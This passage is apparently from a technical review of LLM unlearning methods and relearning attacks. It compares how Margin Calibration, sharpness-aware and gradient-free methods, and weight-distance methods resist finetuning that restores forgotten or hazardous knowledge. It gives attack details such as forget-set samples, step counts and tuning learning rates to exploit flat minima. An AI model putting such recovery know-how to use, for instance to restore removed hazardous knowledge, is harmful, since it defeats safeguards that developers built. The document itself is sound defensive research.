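m ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

For example, if p = 0.02 and the most likely other token has probability 0.10, the margin is −1.6 and the log-odds are −3.9. The inequality is loose whenever the remaining probability is spread over many tokens.

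The theorem then assumes that, at any strict local minimum of the unlearning objective, the retain loss keeps the average log-odds above some floor ℓ*. It follows that

Δ ≥ ℓ* − m(retrained reference),

so the gap is positive if the floor lies above the reference's margin.

The conclusion here depends almost entirely on the floor assumption. The argument for that assumption is that forget and retain text share vocabulary and structure, so suppressing one also hurts the other. On TOFU, about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. As a token is suppressed, a saturating forget loss pushes its probability down less and less, so the retain loss can keep it from falling further. This mechanism is reasonable, but it doesn't amount to a derivation of the floor. It also doesn't cover gradient difference, RMU or UNDIAL, whose forget gradients don't fade in this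 way. Yin and colleagues assume the floor for those methods.

In 34 of the 42 cases, the measured average log-odds exceed the reference's margin, which proves a positive gap without assuming either a floor or convergence. For JensUn on the smallest model, the log-odds are −2.1, which guarantees a gap of at least 1.9, and the actual gap is 3.5. For NPO they are −4.3, slightly below the reference's margin, so they don't guarantee a gap, although the actual gap is 2.0. Checking the log-odds adds little, because the same run of the model gives the margin itself, and the 41 direct measurements are stronger evidence.

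### A forget loss that keeps pushing

If saturation stops forgetting too early, a loss that does not saturate should help. Margin Calibration, the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose, adds the following term for each answer token:

(1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κ(m − m_ref))), with κ = 5

Here m is the model's current margin on the token and m_ref is the reference's margin. Because the margin is the difference between two logits, the push on the correct token's logit has size σ(κ(m − m_ref)), where σ is the logistic function. This push is close to 1 when m is well above m_ref, 0.5 when the two are equal, and less than 0.01 when m is one unit below m_ref.

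Suppose the correct token has probability 0.001, its competitor has probability 0.01, and the target margin is −4. The margin is −2.3, still above the target, so the push is 0.9998. A loss equal to the probability of the correct token would have a push of only 0.001 at this point.

The new term has a lower bound of zero but never reaches it, so it has no finite minimum either and does not make unlearning converge. Yin and colleagues apply it for a fixed 80 steps to a model that has already gone through unlearning. During these steps, they keep the original unlearning loss and use a small penalty to discourage changes in how the model follows ordinary instructions.

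Average ROUGE-L after the attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and all fourteen methods improved. The improvement also appeared in all 97 comparisons across model sizes, forget sets and a different model family. When the attacker had 100 forget examples instead of 20, no treated one-billion-parameter model scored above 0.33. Directly training the model to raise the margins worked no better for the attacker than ordinary finetuning.

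The table shows six of the methods on the one-billion-parameter model. Utility is TOFU's combined score for the behaviour the model should keep.

| Method | Gap before | ROUGE-L after attack | Gap after calibration | ROUGE-L after calibration and attack | Utility after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 0.43 | −91 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 2.8 | 0.47 | −82 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
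| NPO | 2.0 | 0.35 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 3.4 | 0.46 | −43 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| UNDIAL | 3.9 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| JensUn | 3.5 | 0.45 | −73 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Most of these models have margins far below the reference's. With a gap of −73, the ratio of the correct token's probability to its competitor's is e⁷³ times smaller than in the reference. The new term has almost no effect once the margin is slightly below its target, so drops this large probably come from pressure on other tokens and from the original forget loss.

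UNDIAL is the most revealing case for the convergence argument because its forget loss has a reachable minimum. It stopped with the largest gap of the six methods and was the only one that calibration failed to push below the reference. Its fixed target holds the margin in place, as a convergent loss should, but the target in these runs was too high, and a lower one might have given a better result. These experiments suggest that where the minimum is set matters more than whether the loss has one.

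### Resistance or damage

Margin Calibration greatly reduces utility. Average utility falls from 0.27 to 0.11 when both figures are measured with the same evaluation software. The main comparison shows a larger drop, from 0.44 to 0.11, but it uses different software for the two figures.

Such a drop makes the relearning results harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer write sentences will also fail to reproduce forgotten answers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that, among eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, some recovered little hazardous knowledge only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

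Something similar clearly happened in a few of the cases that Yin and colleagues count as successes. After calibration, the eight-billion-parameter JensUn model scored 23.5% on the general exam MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its TOFU utility and its ROUGE-L after the attack were both zero. Very low ROUGE-L scores are suspicious in any case, because a fluent but wrong answer would still share stock words such as "The author's full name is" with the right one and should score well above 0.03.

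Collapse doesn't fully explain these results. On the three- and eight-billion-parameter models, MMLU stayed within about three points of its earlier level for eleven of the fourteen methods. For gradient difference, increasing the penalty on changes to ordinary instruction-following improved both utility, which rose from 0.11 to 0.22, and resistance to the attack, after which ROUGE-L fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Under attack, one calibrated model regained fluent sentences but wrote that the author's full name was "not provided", while the uncalibrated version gave it correctly.

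Yin and colleagues also report that the gap predicts recovery. Across the calibrated and uncalibrated one-billion-parameter models together, the rank correlation between the gap and ROUGE-L after the attack is 0.91. The ordinary correlation is 0.69, and falls to 0.45 on the largest models. Pooling the two groups inflates the correlation because calibration lowers both the gap and ROUGE-L after the attack. Among the fourteen uncalibrated models alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.60. That is still sizeable, but eight of those models use NPO or a close variant, so they don't amount to fourteen independent observations.

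A low margin is also less of a buffer than it appears. Another theorem bounds how far an attack can raise the margin, given the number and size of its steps. In three test attacks, the bound held but was too loose to guarantee anything. For gradient difference, the bound was about 12,600 and the margin rose by 102. For NPO, the bound was 335 and the margin rose by 7.2.

Those actual rises are slightly larger than 91 and 4, the distances by which calibration had pushed the two models below the reference. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples of questions, but it suggests that 20 steps were enough to undo most of the extra suppression. If so, part of the remaining resistance must come from something other than the margin, possibly damage to the model.

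### Whether longer training helps

The claim that longer training is no substitute for changing the loss assumes that the models had already converged. Yin and colleagues did not test this by training longer with any of the fourteen methods.

Singh and colleagues doubled the length of their training runs, which provides a partial test of the claim. Gradient difference, KL and RMU behaved as the claim predicts. JensUn did not, even though its loss saturates, which is supposed to make longer training useless.

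The same result weakens the case for the convergence hypothesis. JensUn's losses were almost constant by step 200. If the parameters had also stopped changing by then, another 200 steps would not have changed the response to finetuning. The fall from 23% to 3% suggests that the parameters were still changing even though the loss was nearly constant, as expected when the loss has no finite minimum.

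The learning-rate schedule leaves some doubt. The rate peaks a tenth of the way through a run and then declines, so a 400-step run spends longer at high rates than a 200-step run and doesn't just add steps at the end. The model may also have converged during the second half of the longer run. An 800-step run would help to test this, because if the model had converged, recovery should stay at about 3% under both mild and severe attacks. The severe attack is necessary because 3% leaves almost no room for improvement.

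On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, doubling training from five epochs to ten gave mixed results before any relearning. Worst-case accuracy on forget questions fell from 22% to 9% for gradient difference, stayed at 6% for JensUn, and rose slightly for NPO, from 50% to 53%. At least the gradient difference model had clearly not converged after five epochs.

Some of the best evidence that more training can help comes from a variant of Margin Calibration for developers who have no retrained reference. It uses the original model's margins as the target instead. An unlearned model's margins are mostly below that target already, and Yin and colleagues describe the new forget term as largely inactive. The forgetting pressure then comes mainly from the original unlearning loss, which still runs alongside an added term that protects retained answers.

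This variant did almost as well as the main one, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.20 after the attack. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.03 for JensUn and from 0.43 to 0.04 for gradient difference. In a separate test of the main version, switching off the original forget loss raised the score for gradient difference from 0.16 to 0.30, so that loss contributed much of the main version's effect.

These runs changed the retain term and trained through a new adapter, so they differ from the original recipe by more than extra epochs. Average utility also fell to 0.07, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from damage to the model. Still, the runs make it hard to argue that the original forget losses could not have produced more forgetting. More likely, many published runs stop because their schedule ends, and some of the models would forget more with further training.

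### Why the two JensUn results differ

JensUn looks almost irreversible in one study and ordinary in the other. The conditions had little in common.

| | Singh and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to forget | Real, from the original training | Invented, from a short finetuning run |
| JensUn model before relearning | 0–1% worst-case accuracy | Forget aggregate of 0.708 |
| Main finetuning data | Unrelated or retain questions | 20 forget examples |
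| Finetuning steps | 600 | 20 |
| Score | Accuracy over many rewordings | ROUGE-L |

The second row, the forget aggregate, matters most. It averages four measures of how well the model still reproduces the forget set, so lower is better. Plain NPO scored 0.296 and gradient difference 0.357, but JensUn scored 0.708, so the JensUn model had forgotten rather little. Tests for whether a model has trained on particular examples, which score 0.5 at chance, averaged 0.995 on the JensUn model. Its ROUGE-L of 0.447 after the attack therefore mostly reflects what unlearning had never removed.

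That failure is due as much to the particular settings as to the loss. When Singh and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0.5 to 5, JensUn's worst-case accuracy on LPF rose from 0% to 48%. Settings that work on one dataset can evidently leave most of the knowledge in place on another. So the TOFU result counts against JensUn as a reliable method, but it doesn't show that a model thoroughly unlearned with JensUn is easy to restore.

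The two scores also measure different things. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the reference sentence names Paris as the capital of France. The wrong reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 on ROUGE-L, while the correct reply "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5. So a score of 0.447 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were correct, and it is hard to compare with an accuracy of 3%.

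The attack with twenty forget examples from TOFU is shorter than the attack with six hundred steps on retain questions, but its data is more relevant. The forget examples contain facts about some of the same authors as the test questions, and often their names. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that finetuning on data from the forgotten domain restored more than finetuning on other data, so the results on retain questions may not carry over to attackers who have part of the forget set.

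Even the ranking of older methods depends on such choices. On LPF, models unlearned with RMU recovered much less than those unlearned with gradient difference. But *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* generally found gradient difference and NPO more robust in its benchmark than RMU and methods that train refusals. A ranking on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the losses themselves.

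### A fair joint test

A test that could settle the question would start from one model and compare forget losses while holding the retain loss fixed. The losses should include KL and Jensen–Shannon with the same refusal, and KL to a softened refusal with a target probability of, say, 99%. The softened refusal is essential because it has a finite minimum but is otherwise almost identical to the ordinary refusal, so comparing the two isolates the property that the convergence argument relies on.

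The learning rate needs more care, because the best rate differs between losses. One solution is to try several rates for each loss and compare models that have forgotten equally well with a similar drop in utility. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) is a good example of this kind of comparison. It saves a checkpoint after every epoch until damage to general text prediction reaches a limit, which is the same for every method, and attacks each checkpoint separately. It then compares checkpoints with nearly identical forget accuracy, so a method can't look robust just because its forget accuracy was lower before the attack or because it ruined the model.

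The finetuning data should also stay the same, including the form of the questions, and the attack should run long enough to record peak recovery. The test should include both kinds of finetuning data used so far, retain questions and a small part of the forget set. On TOFU, the retrained reference should go through the same attacks to show how much a model can learn from the finetuning data alone. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether a fall from 23% to 3% is typical.

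Finally, unlearning should continue for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps at a constant learning rate, with the gradient and the answer margin recorded at each point. If settling at a minimum protects a model, the softened refusal should resist relearning at least as well as the ordinary one, and its resistance should stop changing once the gradient has vanished. If continued suppression protects the model instead, the ordinary refusal should keep getting harder to reverse while the softened refusal's resistance levels off.

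## Whether a flat minimum resists relearning

The convergence argument applies equally to all minima, but the loss rises steeply around some and gradually around others, which are called flat. Finetuning that moves a model a given distance should restore less of what was unlearned if the model starts at a flat minimum. If so, the flatness of the loss around an unlearned model may protect it better than convergence does. Fan and colleagues developed this idea using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique other researchers had introduced to help models generalise.

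### Preparing for the worst small move

Whoever unlearns a model can't know how later finetuning will change its parameters. Fan and colleagues therefore prepare for the worst change δ of length at most ρ:

min_θ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L_f(θ + δ) + λL_r(θ) ]

Finding the exact maximum in billions of dimensions is impractical. For a small δ, however, the forget loss is approximately L_f(θ) + δᵀ∇L_f(θ), which is largest when δ points along the gradient:

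δ* = ρ∇L_f / ‖∇L_f‖

Substituting this back turns the maximum into

L_f(θ) + ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖,

so to first order the method adds a penalty on the steepness of the forget loss. In training, each step computes the gradient, moves the parameters a distance ρ along it, computes the forget gradient again at the new position, and applies that second gradient to the original parameters. The extra computation is expensive. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, measured 11.1 seconds per step for NPO with SAM and 6.5 seconds for plain NPO.

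An exact solution to the inner problem would account for every weight change shorter than ρ, including those made by ordinary finetuning. But finetuning can easily move the weights further than ρ. In the first steps of full finetuning with Adam, nearly every parameter moves by about the learning rate. With seven billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.00001, one step has a length of about 0.8, while a common radius for SAM in image classification is 0.05. Only part of the step points in a harmful direction, but there may be hundreds of steps. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) uses a similar perturbation and cautions that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

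The approximation also protects only the direction of the forget loss gradient, which is the right one if the relearner minimises −L_f, as Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation. If the relearner finetunes on the forget set, this assumption holds for gradient ascent, where −L_f is the ordinary finetuning loss, but fails for a saturating loss. Suppose the forget loss is the probability of the correct token, and two tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The forget gradient is 90 times larger on the first token's logit than on the second's, whereas ordinary finetuning pushes both up about equally. If the two logits depend on separate parameters and are equally sensitive to them, the direction SAM protects is about 47 degrees from the finetuning direction.

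### What the penalty does near a resting point

At an exact minimum of the forget loss, the gradient is zero, so the first-order penalty is also zero, however narrow the minimum. For the loss ½h(θ − 4)², the penalty is ρh|θ − 4|, which is zero at θ = 4 whether the curvature h is 1 or 100. But the exact worst-case rise in loss from that point, ½hρ², is a hundred times larger when h is 100. Any protection at such a minimum must therefore come from curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out.

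The training procedure does respond to curvature, because it computes the second gradient some distance from the current weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a model in the narrow valley (h = 100) keeps jumping between points 0.1 either side of the minimum, while in the wide valley (h = 1) it stays within about 0.0005. These jumps can carry a model out of a narrow valley, so SAM may still favour flat minima, though the penalty formula doesn't explain why.

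The penalty has a more direct effect where the forget and retain gradients cancel. In the earlier example, with forget loss ½(θ − 4)², retain loss ½θ² and λ = 1, unlearning settles at θ = 2. Adding the penalty with ρ = 1 moves that point to θ = 2.5. The forget gradient there is 1.5 instead of 2, so the first step of retain training raises the forget loss by less. But the curvature is the same everywhere in this example, so the model hasn't moved to a flatter region. It has forgotten more at the expense of the retain loss, and reducing λ from 1 to 0.6 would have had the same effect.

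A sharpness-aware model can therefore resist relearning better just because it has forgotten more or been damaged more, so testing whether flatness itself helps requires comparing models that match on both before the attack.

### Recovery after sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan and colleagues found that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging it over random changes to the weights, made relearning harder on WMDP and MUSE. Later studies used their method as a baseline, and some of the results were less favourable.

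Yan and colleagues finetuned models on samples from the MUSE-Books forget set. The three ROUGE scores below, each out of 100, measure how closely a model continues the original text and how well it answers questions about the forgotten and retained material.

| Relearning steps | Method | Forgotten text | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | NPO | 3.2 | 0.3 | 32.6 |
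| 50 | NPO with SAM | 3.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 75 | NPO | 10.7 | 16.5 | 52.9 |
| 75 | NPO with SAM | 8.2 | 13.3 | 29.0 |
| 100 | NPO | 20.6 | 34.1 | 61.3 |
| 100 | NPO with SAM | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |

After 75 steps the SAM model looks slightly more resistant, but it has also regained much less of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. By 100 steps the two models have recovered about the same amount of it. SAM still reduces verbatim recall by a quarter, but its advantage on forgotten knowledge has disappeared. So at least some of the apparent resistance at 75 steps probably came from damage that further finetuning repaired.

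These recovery figures should also be compared with the scores of a reference model trained without the books. On the same benchmark, Choi and colleagues report that this reference scores 14.3 on the forgotten text and 28.9 on knowledge of it, while the original model scores 99.8 and 59.4. After 100 relearning steps, both NPO models are much closer to the reference than to the original. Much of the early "recovery" may therefore only undo excessive suppression, although the same finetuning would raise the reference's scores too.

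### The cost of flattening the forget loss

Choi and colleagues compared several methods on WMDP after tuning them to forget roughly the same amount. Average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions was around 26% for every method, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original model, Zephyr-7B-beta, scored 58.1% on MMLU. After unlearning, it scored 41.4% with the method of Fan and colleagues and 53.5% with Sharp Min–Max, which flattens the retain loss and sharpens the forget loss.

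The methods differ in other respects, so flattening the forget loss may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the one-parameter example, in which the penalty acts like a smaller weight on retention. This comparison doesn't measure recovery, but it implies that a fair relearning test would have to allow plain NPO the same 17-point drop in MMLU.

The method that Choi and colleagues propose, SAUL, sets an explicit stopping condition to limit this damage. It requires the ordinary training loss on the forget set, ℓ_f, to reach a threshold α, and adjusts the weight ν on forgetting after each step:

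ν ← max(0, ν + μ(α − ℓ_f))

μ controls how fast the weight ν changes. While ℓ_f is below α, the model has not unlearned enough, and ν rises. Once ℓ_f exceeds α, ν falls and eventually reaches zero, after which only retain training continues. If that training brings forgotten answers back, ν rises again. This correction stops when unlearning stops, so it cannot counter later finetuning.

Choi and colleagues tried this controller and sharpness-aware updates, separately and together, on the smallest TOFU forget set, which covers two authors. All four versions removed nearly everything about those authors. The score below combines accuracy on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

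| | Ordinary updates | Sharpness-aware updates |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping condition | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| With stopping condition | 66.0 | 72.8 |

Sharpness-aware updates lowered usefulness when forgetting could continue without limit, but raised it when the controller could stop the forgetting. That gain might come entirely from smoothing the retain loss, since these updates smooth both the retain and forget losses.

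### Probing several nearby points

*Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StableUN, which tests several perturbed positions per step where SAM tests one. StableUN takes a trial unlearning step, then perturbs the resulting weights in ways drawn at random from a set of four: two follow the gradient, one averages the weights with earlier checkpoints, and one adds random noise. It uses the average forget loss at these positions as an extra training term. It also measures the retain loss after the trial step, and if the forgetting and retention gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the forgetting gradient.

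This produced some of the strongest results of any smoothing method. The attack on MUSE used random samples of the forget set, and each cell shows the score before and after the attack.

| Benchmark and method | Forgotten text | Forgotten knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 0.0 → 43.8 | 0.0 → 39.6 |
| Books, NPO with StableUN | 0.0 → 15.2 | 0.0 → 18.4 |
| News, NPO | 12.2 → 46.7 | 44.2 → 50.2 |
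| News, NPO with StableUN | 10.7 → 21.5 | 42.3 → 50.8 |
| News, RMU | 5.4 → 42.4 | 24.2 → 53.6 |
| News, RMU with StableUN | 2.7 → 20.3 | 23.2 → 25.1 |

Each pair was reasonably well matched before the attack. Retained knowledge differed by less than three points within each pair, so a greater loss of usefulness can't easily explain the improvement. The match is less certain on Books, where the forgetting scores are all zero and may not reflect large differences in how unlikely the answers have become. On News, NPO had removed little knowledge, and StableUN did nothing to prevent that knowledge from returning.

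Wu and colleagues' explanation is weaker than their results. They argue that ordinary unlearning drives models into sharp minima because optimisers tend to move into steep regions. But their example is gradient ascent, whose loss has no minimum, and their plot of the loss around the unlearned model marks a direction of steepest descent at the model's position, so the model is on a slope rather than at a minimum. Plain gradient descent also tends to overshoot very sharp minima rather than settle in them. The plot covers only two directions out of billions, so it might not show the steepness that affects relearning.

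Models can also be averaged after unlearning. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) finds that averaged models resist finetuning on Wikipedia text, and attributes this to a smoother loss landscape.

### Smoothing representations as well as weights

Yan and colleagues combine SAM with a second kind of smoothing, applied to the model's internal activations. They train a small classifier, or probe, to distinguish forget text from harmless text using one layer's activations. While training it, they perturb the activations in the directions that most increase the probe's error, so that it learns a wider boundary. They freeze the probe and train the language model until the probe classifies its activations on forget text as harmless. A third component, gradient separation, removes any part of the forget gradient that is parallel to the retain gradient.

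They call the full method PRISM and tested it with each component removed. On MUSE-Books, every version scored zero on both measures of forgetting before the attack. After 100 relearning steps, the scores were:

| Version | Forgotten text | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| Without weight smoothing | 16.7 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
| Without activation smoothing | 11.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
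| Without gradient separation | 15.7 | 29.1 | 58.4 |

Smoothing the weights cuts verbatim recall by more than half but leaves the recovery of knowledge unchanged. Removing gradient separation raises verbatim recall almost as much as removing weight smoothing does. Only activation smoothing clearly reduces the recovery of knowledge, by eight points.

SAM with NPO showed the same difference between recall of text and recall of knowledge after 100 steps, and so did StableUN with NPO on News. Output length may explain this. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.98, it completes a 50-token passage correctly 36% of the time. At 0.95 per token, this falls to 8%, while the chance of completing a three-token answer only falls from 94% to 86%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because ROUGE gives partial credit, but a small loss of accuracy should still hurt long passages more than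 short answers. The pattern isn't universal, since StableUN reduced both kinds of recall on Books. Where it appears, it is discouraging for efforts to remove dangerous knowledge, which rarely depends on exact wording.

### Cruder optimisers

The crudest optimiser that Lang and colleagues tested never computes a gradient. It moves the weights slightly in random directions u, measures how the loss changes, and uses

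(1/q) Σ_i [L(θ + μu_i) − L(θ − μu_i)] / (2μ) · u_i

as an estimate, where q is the number of directions and μ the size of the test move. On average, this estimate points along the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L over random moves of size μ. Such an optimiser therefore trains on a smoothed landscape without any change to the objective.

However, random smoothing is much weaker than preparing for the worst move, because near a minimum it penalises only the average curvature, not the largest. Suppose a billion-parameter model has 100 directions with curvature 100 and is flat in all others. The largest curvature is then ten million times the average, and random smoothing does very little to steer the optimiser away from the few sharp directions that a relearner would use.

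In their experiments on MUSE-Books, the crude optimiser nevertheless allowed less recovery after 100 relearning steps than any other single optimiser they compared. Gradient-based training on a randomly smoothed loss also helped, but less, which suggests that smoothing isn't the whole explanation. Optimisers that keep only the sign of each gradient entry sometimes improved resistance to relearning, but they helped more against rounding of the weights. Lang and colleagues compare keeping only the sign to filtering out noise. However, this filtering affects only the updates made during unlearning, and a relearner can use another optimiser.

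The methods had produced different amounts of forgetting before the attack. The figures below are for NPO on TOFU with twenty authors to forget. The hybrid alternates between blocks of Adam steps and gradient-free steps.

| Model | Probability of forgotten answers (%) | ROUGE-L on forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0 | 99.8 | 63.2 |
| Retrained reference | 14.8 | 39.9 | 61.3 |
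| Adam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Gradient-free | 30.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 | 1.8 | 61.5 |

Before the attack, the gradient-free model retained more of the material it was meant to forget than the Adam model did, but it scored lower as relearning continued. This difference in starting points strengthens the evidence, because deeper initial suppression can't explain the lower scores. The hybrid is a fairer comparison with Adam because both had removed nearly all of the material. The hybrid was more useful than the Adam model and more resistant to relearning. It also resisted relearning better than SAM on MUSE-Books and WMDP.

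None of this shows that the resistant models lie in flatter minima. Lang and colleagues found that performance held steady in blends of the Adam model and the models trained with gradient signs, but not in blends of the Adam model and the gradient-free one. They infer that the gradient-free model occupies a separate basin, but a separate basin could be flat or sharp.

### Directions that flatness leaves exposed

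Flatness is usually summarised in a single number, but relearning may require changes along only a few directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation based on how activations vary across the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few directions account for most of this variation. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Models trained with SAM reportedly follow the same pattern.

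A simplified theory gives the fraction recovered along direction k after T relearning steps as about

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. A sharpness penalty doesn't tell the optimiser to use the second kind of direction.

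The proposed remedy removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. On its own, it helps only a little. When an attacker finetuned on 80% of WMDP's cybersecurity forget set and tested on the rest, accuracy was 54.6% for RMU and 53.9% with the remedy, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The remedy worked better when combined with a technique that also removes dominant directions from the gradients. For one unlearning loss, adding the remedy to that technique reduced accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%, even though it raised accuracy before the attack from 20.2% to 25.9%. Where the changes lie therefore seems to matter, but restricting the loss alone doesn't move them much.

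### Starting from a flat model

Flatness before unlearning is a separate matter. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, studied grokking, in which a model first fits its training data and starts to generalise well only after much more training. Grokked models tend to lie in flatter regions. To test whether flatness explains why they are easier to unlearn, Liang and Li compared them with models trained with SAM on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

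After gradient ascent on a forget set at the 15% setting, accuracy on the forgotten images was 11.8% for an ordinary early-stopped model, 8.7% for the SAM model and 6.4% for the grokked one. Accuracy on the retained images was 24.8%, 47.2% and 48.3%, respectively. Compared with the early-stopped model, SAM gave most of the grokked model's improvement in retention and about half its improvement in forgetting. The grokked model outperformed the SAM model on eleven of twelve measurements across two unlearning methods and two forget-set sizes. However, unlearning badly damaged all three models, since the early-stopped model had classified about 90% of test images correctly beforehand.

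Another comparison used models built from locally linear pieces, which are also flat and about as accurate as the grokked ones. After gradient ascent at the same setting, these models still classified 15.9% of the forgotten images correctly, so they forgot less than the early-stopped model. Liang and Li attribute the difference to how much the forget and retain gradients overlap. Their cosine similarity was 0.999 in the early-stopped model, 0.815 in the locally linear one and 0.426 in the grokked one.

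These experiments measure how selectively a model forgets. A model that is easy to change might also relearn easily. If the smaller gradient overlap persisted after unlearning, a grokked model should recover less of the forgotten knowledge when trained on retain data, but its flatness wouldn't be the reason.

### Flat ground allows larger steps

A relearner who can choose the learning rate can also take advantage of flatness. At a fixed rate, a flatter loss takes longer to minimize, but the relearner can avoid this delay by raising the rate. Gradient descent on a loss with curvature h is stable for learning rates up to 2/h, so lower curvature allows a higher rate. If the relearning loss is ½hθ², a rate of 1/h reaches the minimum in one step, whether h is 1 or 100.

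When curvature differs between directions, flattening can speed up relearning. Suppose the sharpest direction has curvature 100 and the forgotten content lies along a direction with curvature 1. At a learning rate of 1/100, covering 90% of the distance to the forgotten content takes about 230 steps. If smoothing reduces the sharpest curvature to 10 and leaves the other unchanged, the relearner can use a learning rate of 1/10 and cover the same distance in about 22 steps.

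This applies to the curvature of the relearning loss, which smoothing the forget loss may or may not reduce. Adam also rescales each parameter's steps, so the limit is less simple in practice. But an attack at one fixed learning rate can't distinguish a model that has lost the content from one that would relearn it with larger steps. A test of flatness should therefore tune the relearning rate separately for the flat and sharp models.

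## Whether distance and a separate basin resist relearning

A flat region around an unlearned model may offer little protection if the original model is close by. Training can settle at a new optimum whose parameters differ only slightly from the original's, and a short finetuning run could then reverse the change. Singh and colleagues guessed that their longest runs resisted relearning because the model had moved further from the original. Relearning could be harder if the two sets of parameters are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss.

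### Distance and loss barriers

If θ_0 is the original model and θ_u the unlearned one, the distance between them is usually the Euclidean length of the difference, ‖θ_u − θ_0‖. To look for a ridge, one evaluates the loss along the straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_0 + tθ_u, for t from 0 to 1.

The loss barrier is the highest rise above the worse of the two endpoints:

B = max_t L(θ(t)) − max{L(θ_0), L(θ_u)}.

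Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss has no barrier along the straight line between them. The one-parameter loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a value of 1 halfway between them, so its barrier is 1. Gradient descent with small steps stays in whichever valley it starts in. If we stretch the curve horizontally by a factor of ten, the minima are ten times further apart but the barrier is still 1. The loss ½θ² has no barrier between any two points, however distant. A large distance and a barrier can therefore each occur without the other.

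A barrier can resist relearning only if it is in the loss the relearner minimises. Even a high barrier may not stop finetuning, because a large model's parameter space has many paths around it and the content may return long before the parameters get back to θ_0.

### Images that return without being shown

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, then tried to make it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that picture. A reference model retrained without the 500 pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly.

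Three of the unlearning methods, including SCRUB, lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to about 50%, close to the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues then finetuned the models for ten epochs on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the reference stayed at about 50%. The same thing happened when the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes.

The contrast with the reference rules out ordinary generalisation from the retained images as the explanation. A standard privacy test, which uses a model's loss to predict whether the model trained on a given image, would have missed the problem. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference, where chance is 50%. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the finetuning images were new to the model than when they came from the retain set. This fits the account in which finetuning on retain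 data undoes a compromise between two losses, although new images still produced some recovery.

The models that recovered easily had moved only a short distance during unlearning. SCRUB's model was also linearly connected to the original, with no drop in accuracy along the line between them. The retrained reference was not linearly connected to the original, even though both had started from the same random initialisation. The more resistant existing methods penalised large weights while finetuning on the retain set, and their models had moved further.

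### Pushing the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues then built three methods meant to separate the unlearned model from the original.

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then finetunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg minimises the retain loss minus a multiple of the distance from the original, which amounts to L_r(θ) − μ‖θ − θ_0‖.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the current model, to create a barrier.

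The first two methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones. They are hard to fit into the convergence argument because neither has a forget loss or uses the forget set. The distance term in Weight Dist Reg also has no lower bound, so its objective may not have a minimum.

CBFT produced a higher barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. It resisted relearning less well than the other two on CIFAR-10, but strongly on CIFAR-100. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does.

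They also varied the length of unlearning for two methods. The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes before and after finetuning on retain data.

| Unlearning epochs | Weight decay, before | Weight decay, after | Weight Distortion, before | Weight Distortion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 61 |
| 10 | 95 | 99 | 53 | 61 |
| 50 | 60 | 82 | 51 | 60 |
| 100 | 42 | 66 | 46 | 59 |

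Finetuning with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, produced resistance to relearning only after a long run. Weight Distortion produced about as much resistance after one epoch as after a hundred, so its protection came from the initial noise and depended very little on where later training settled.

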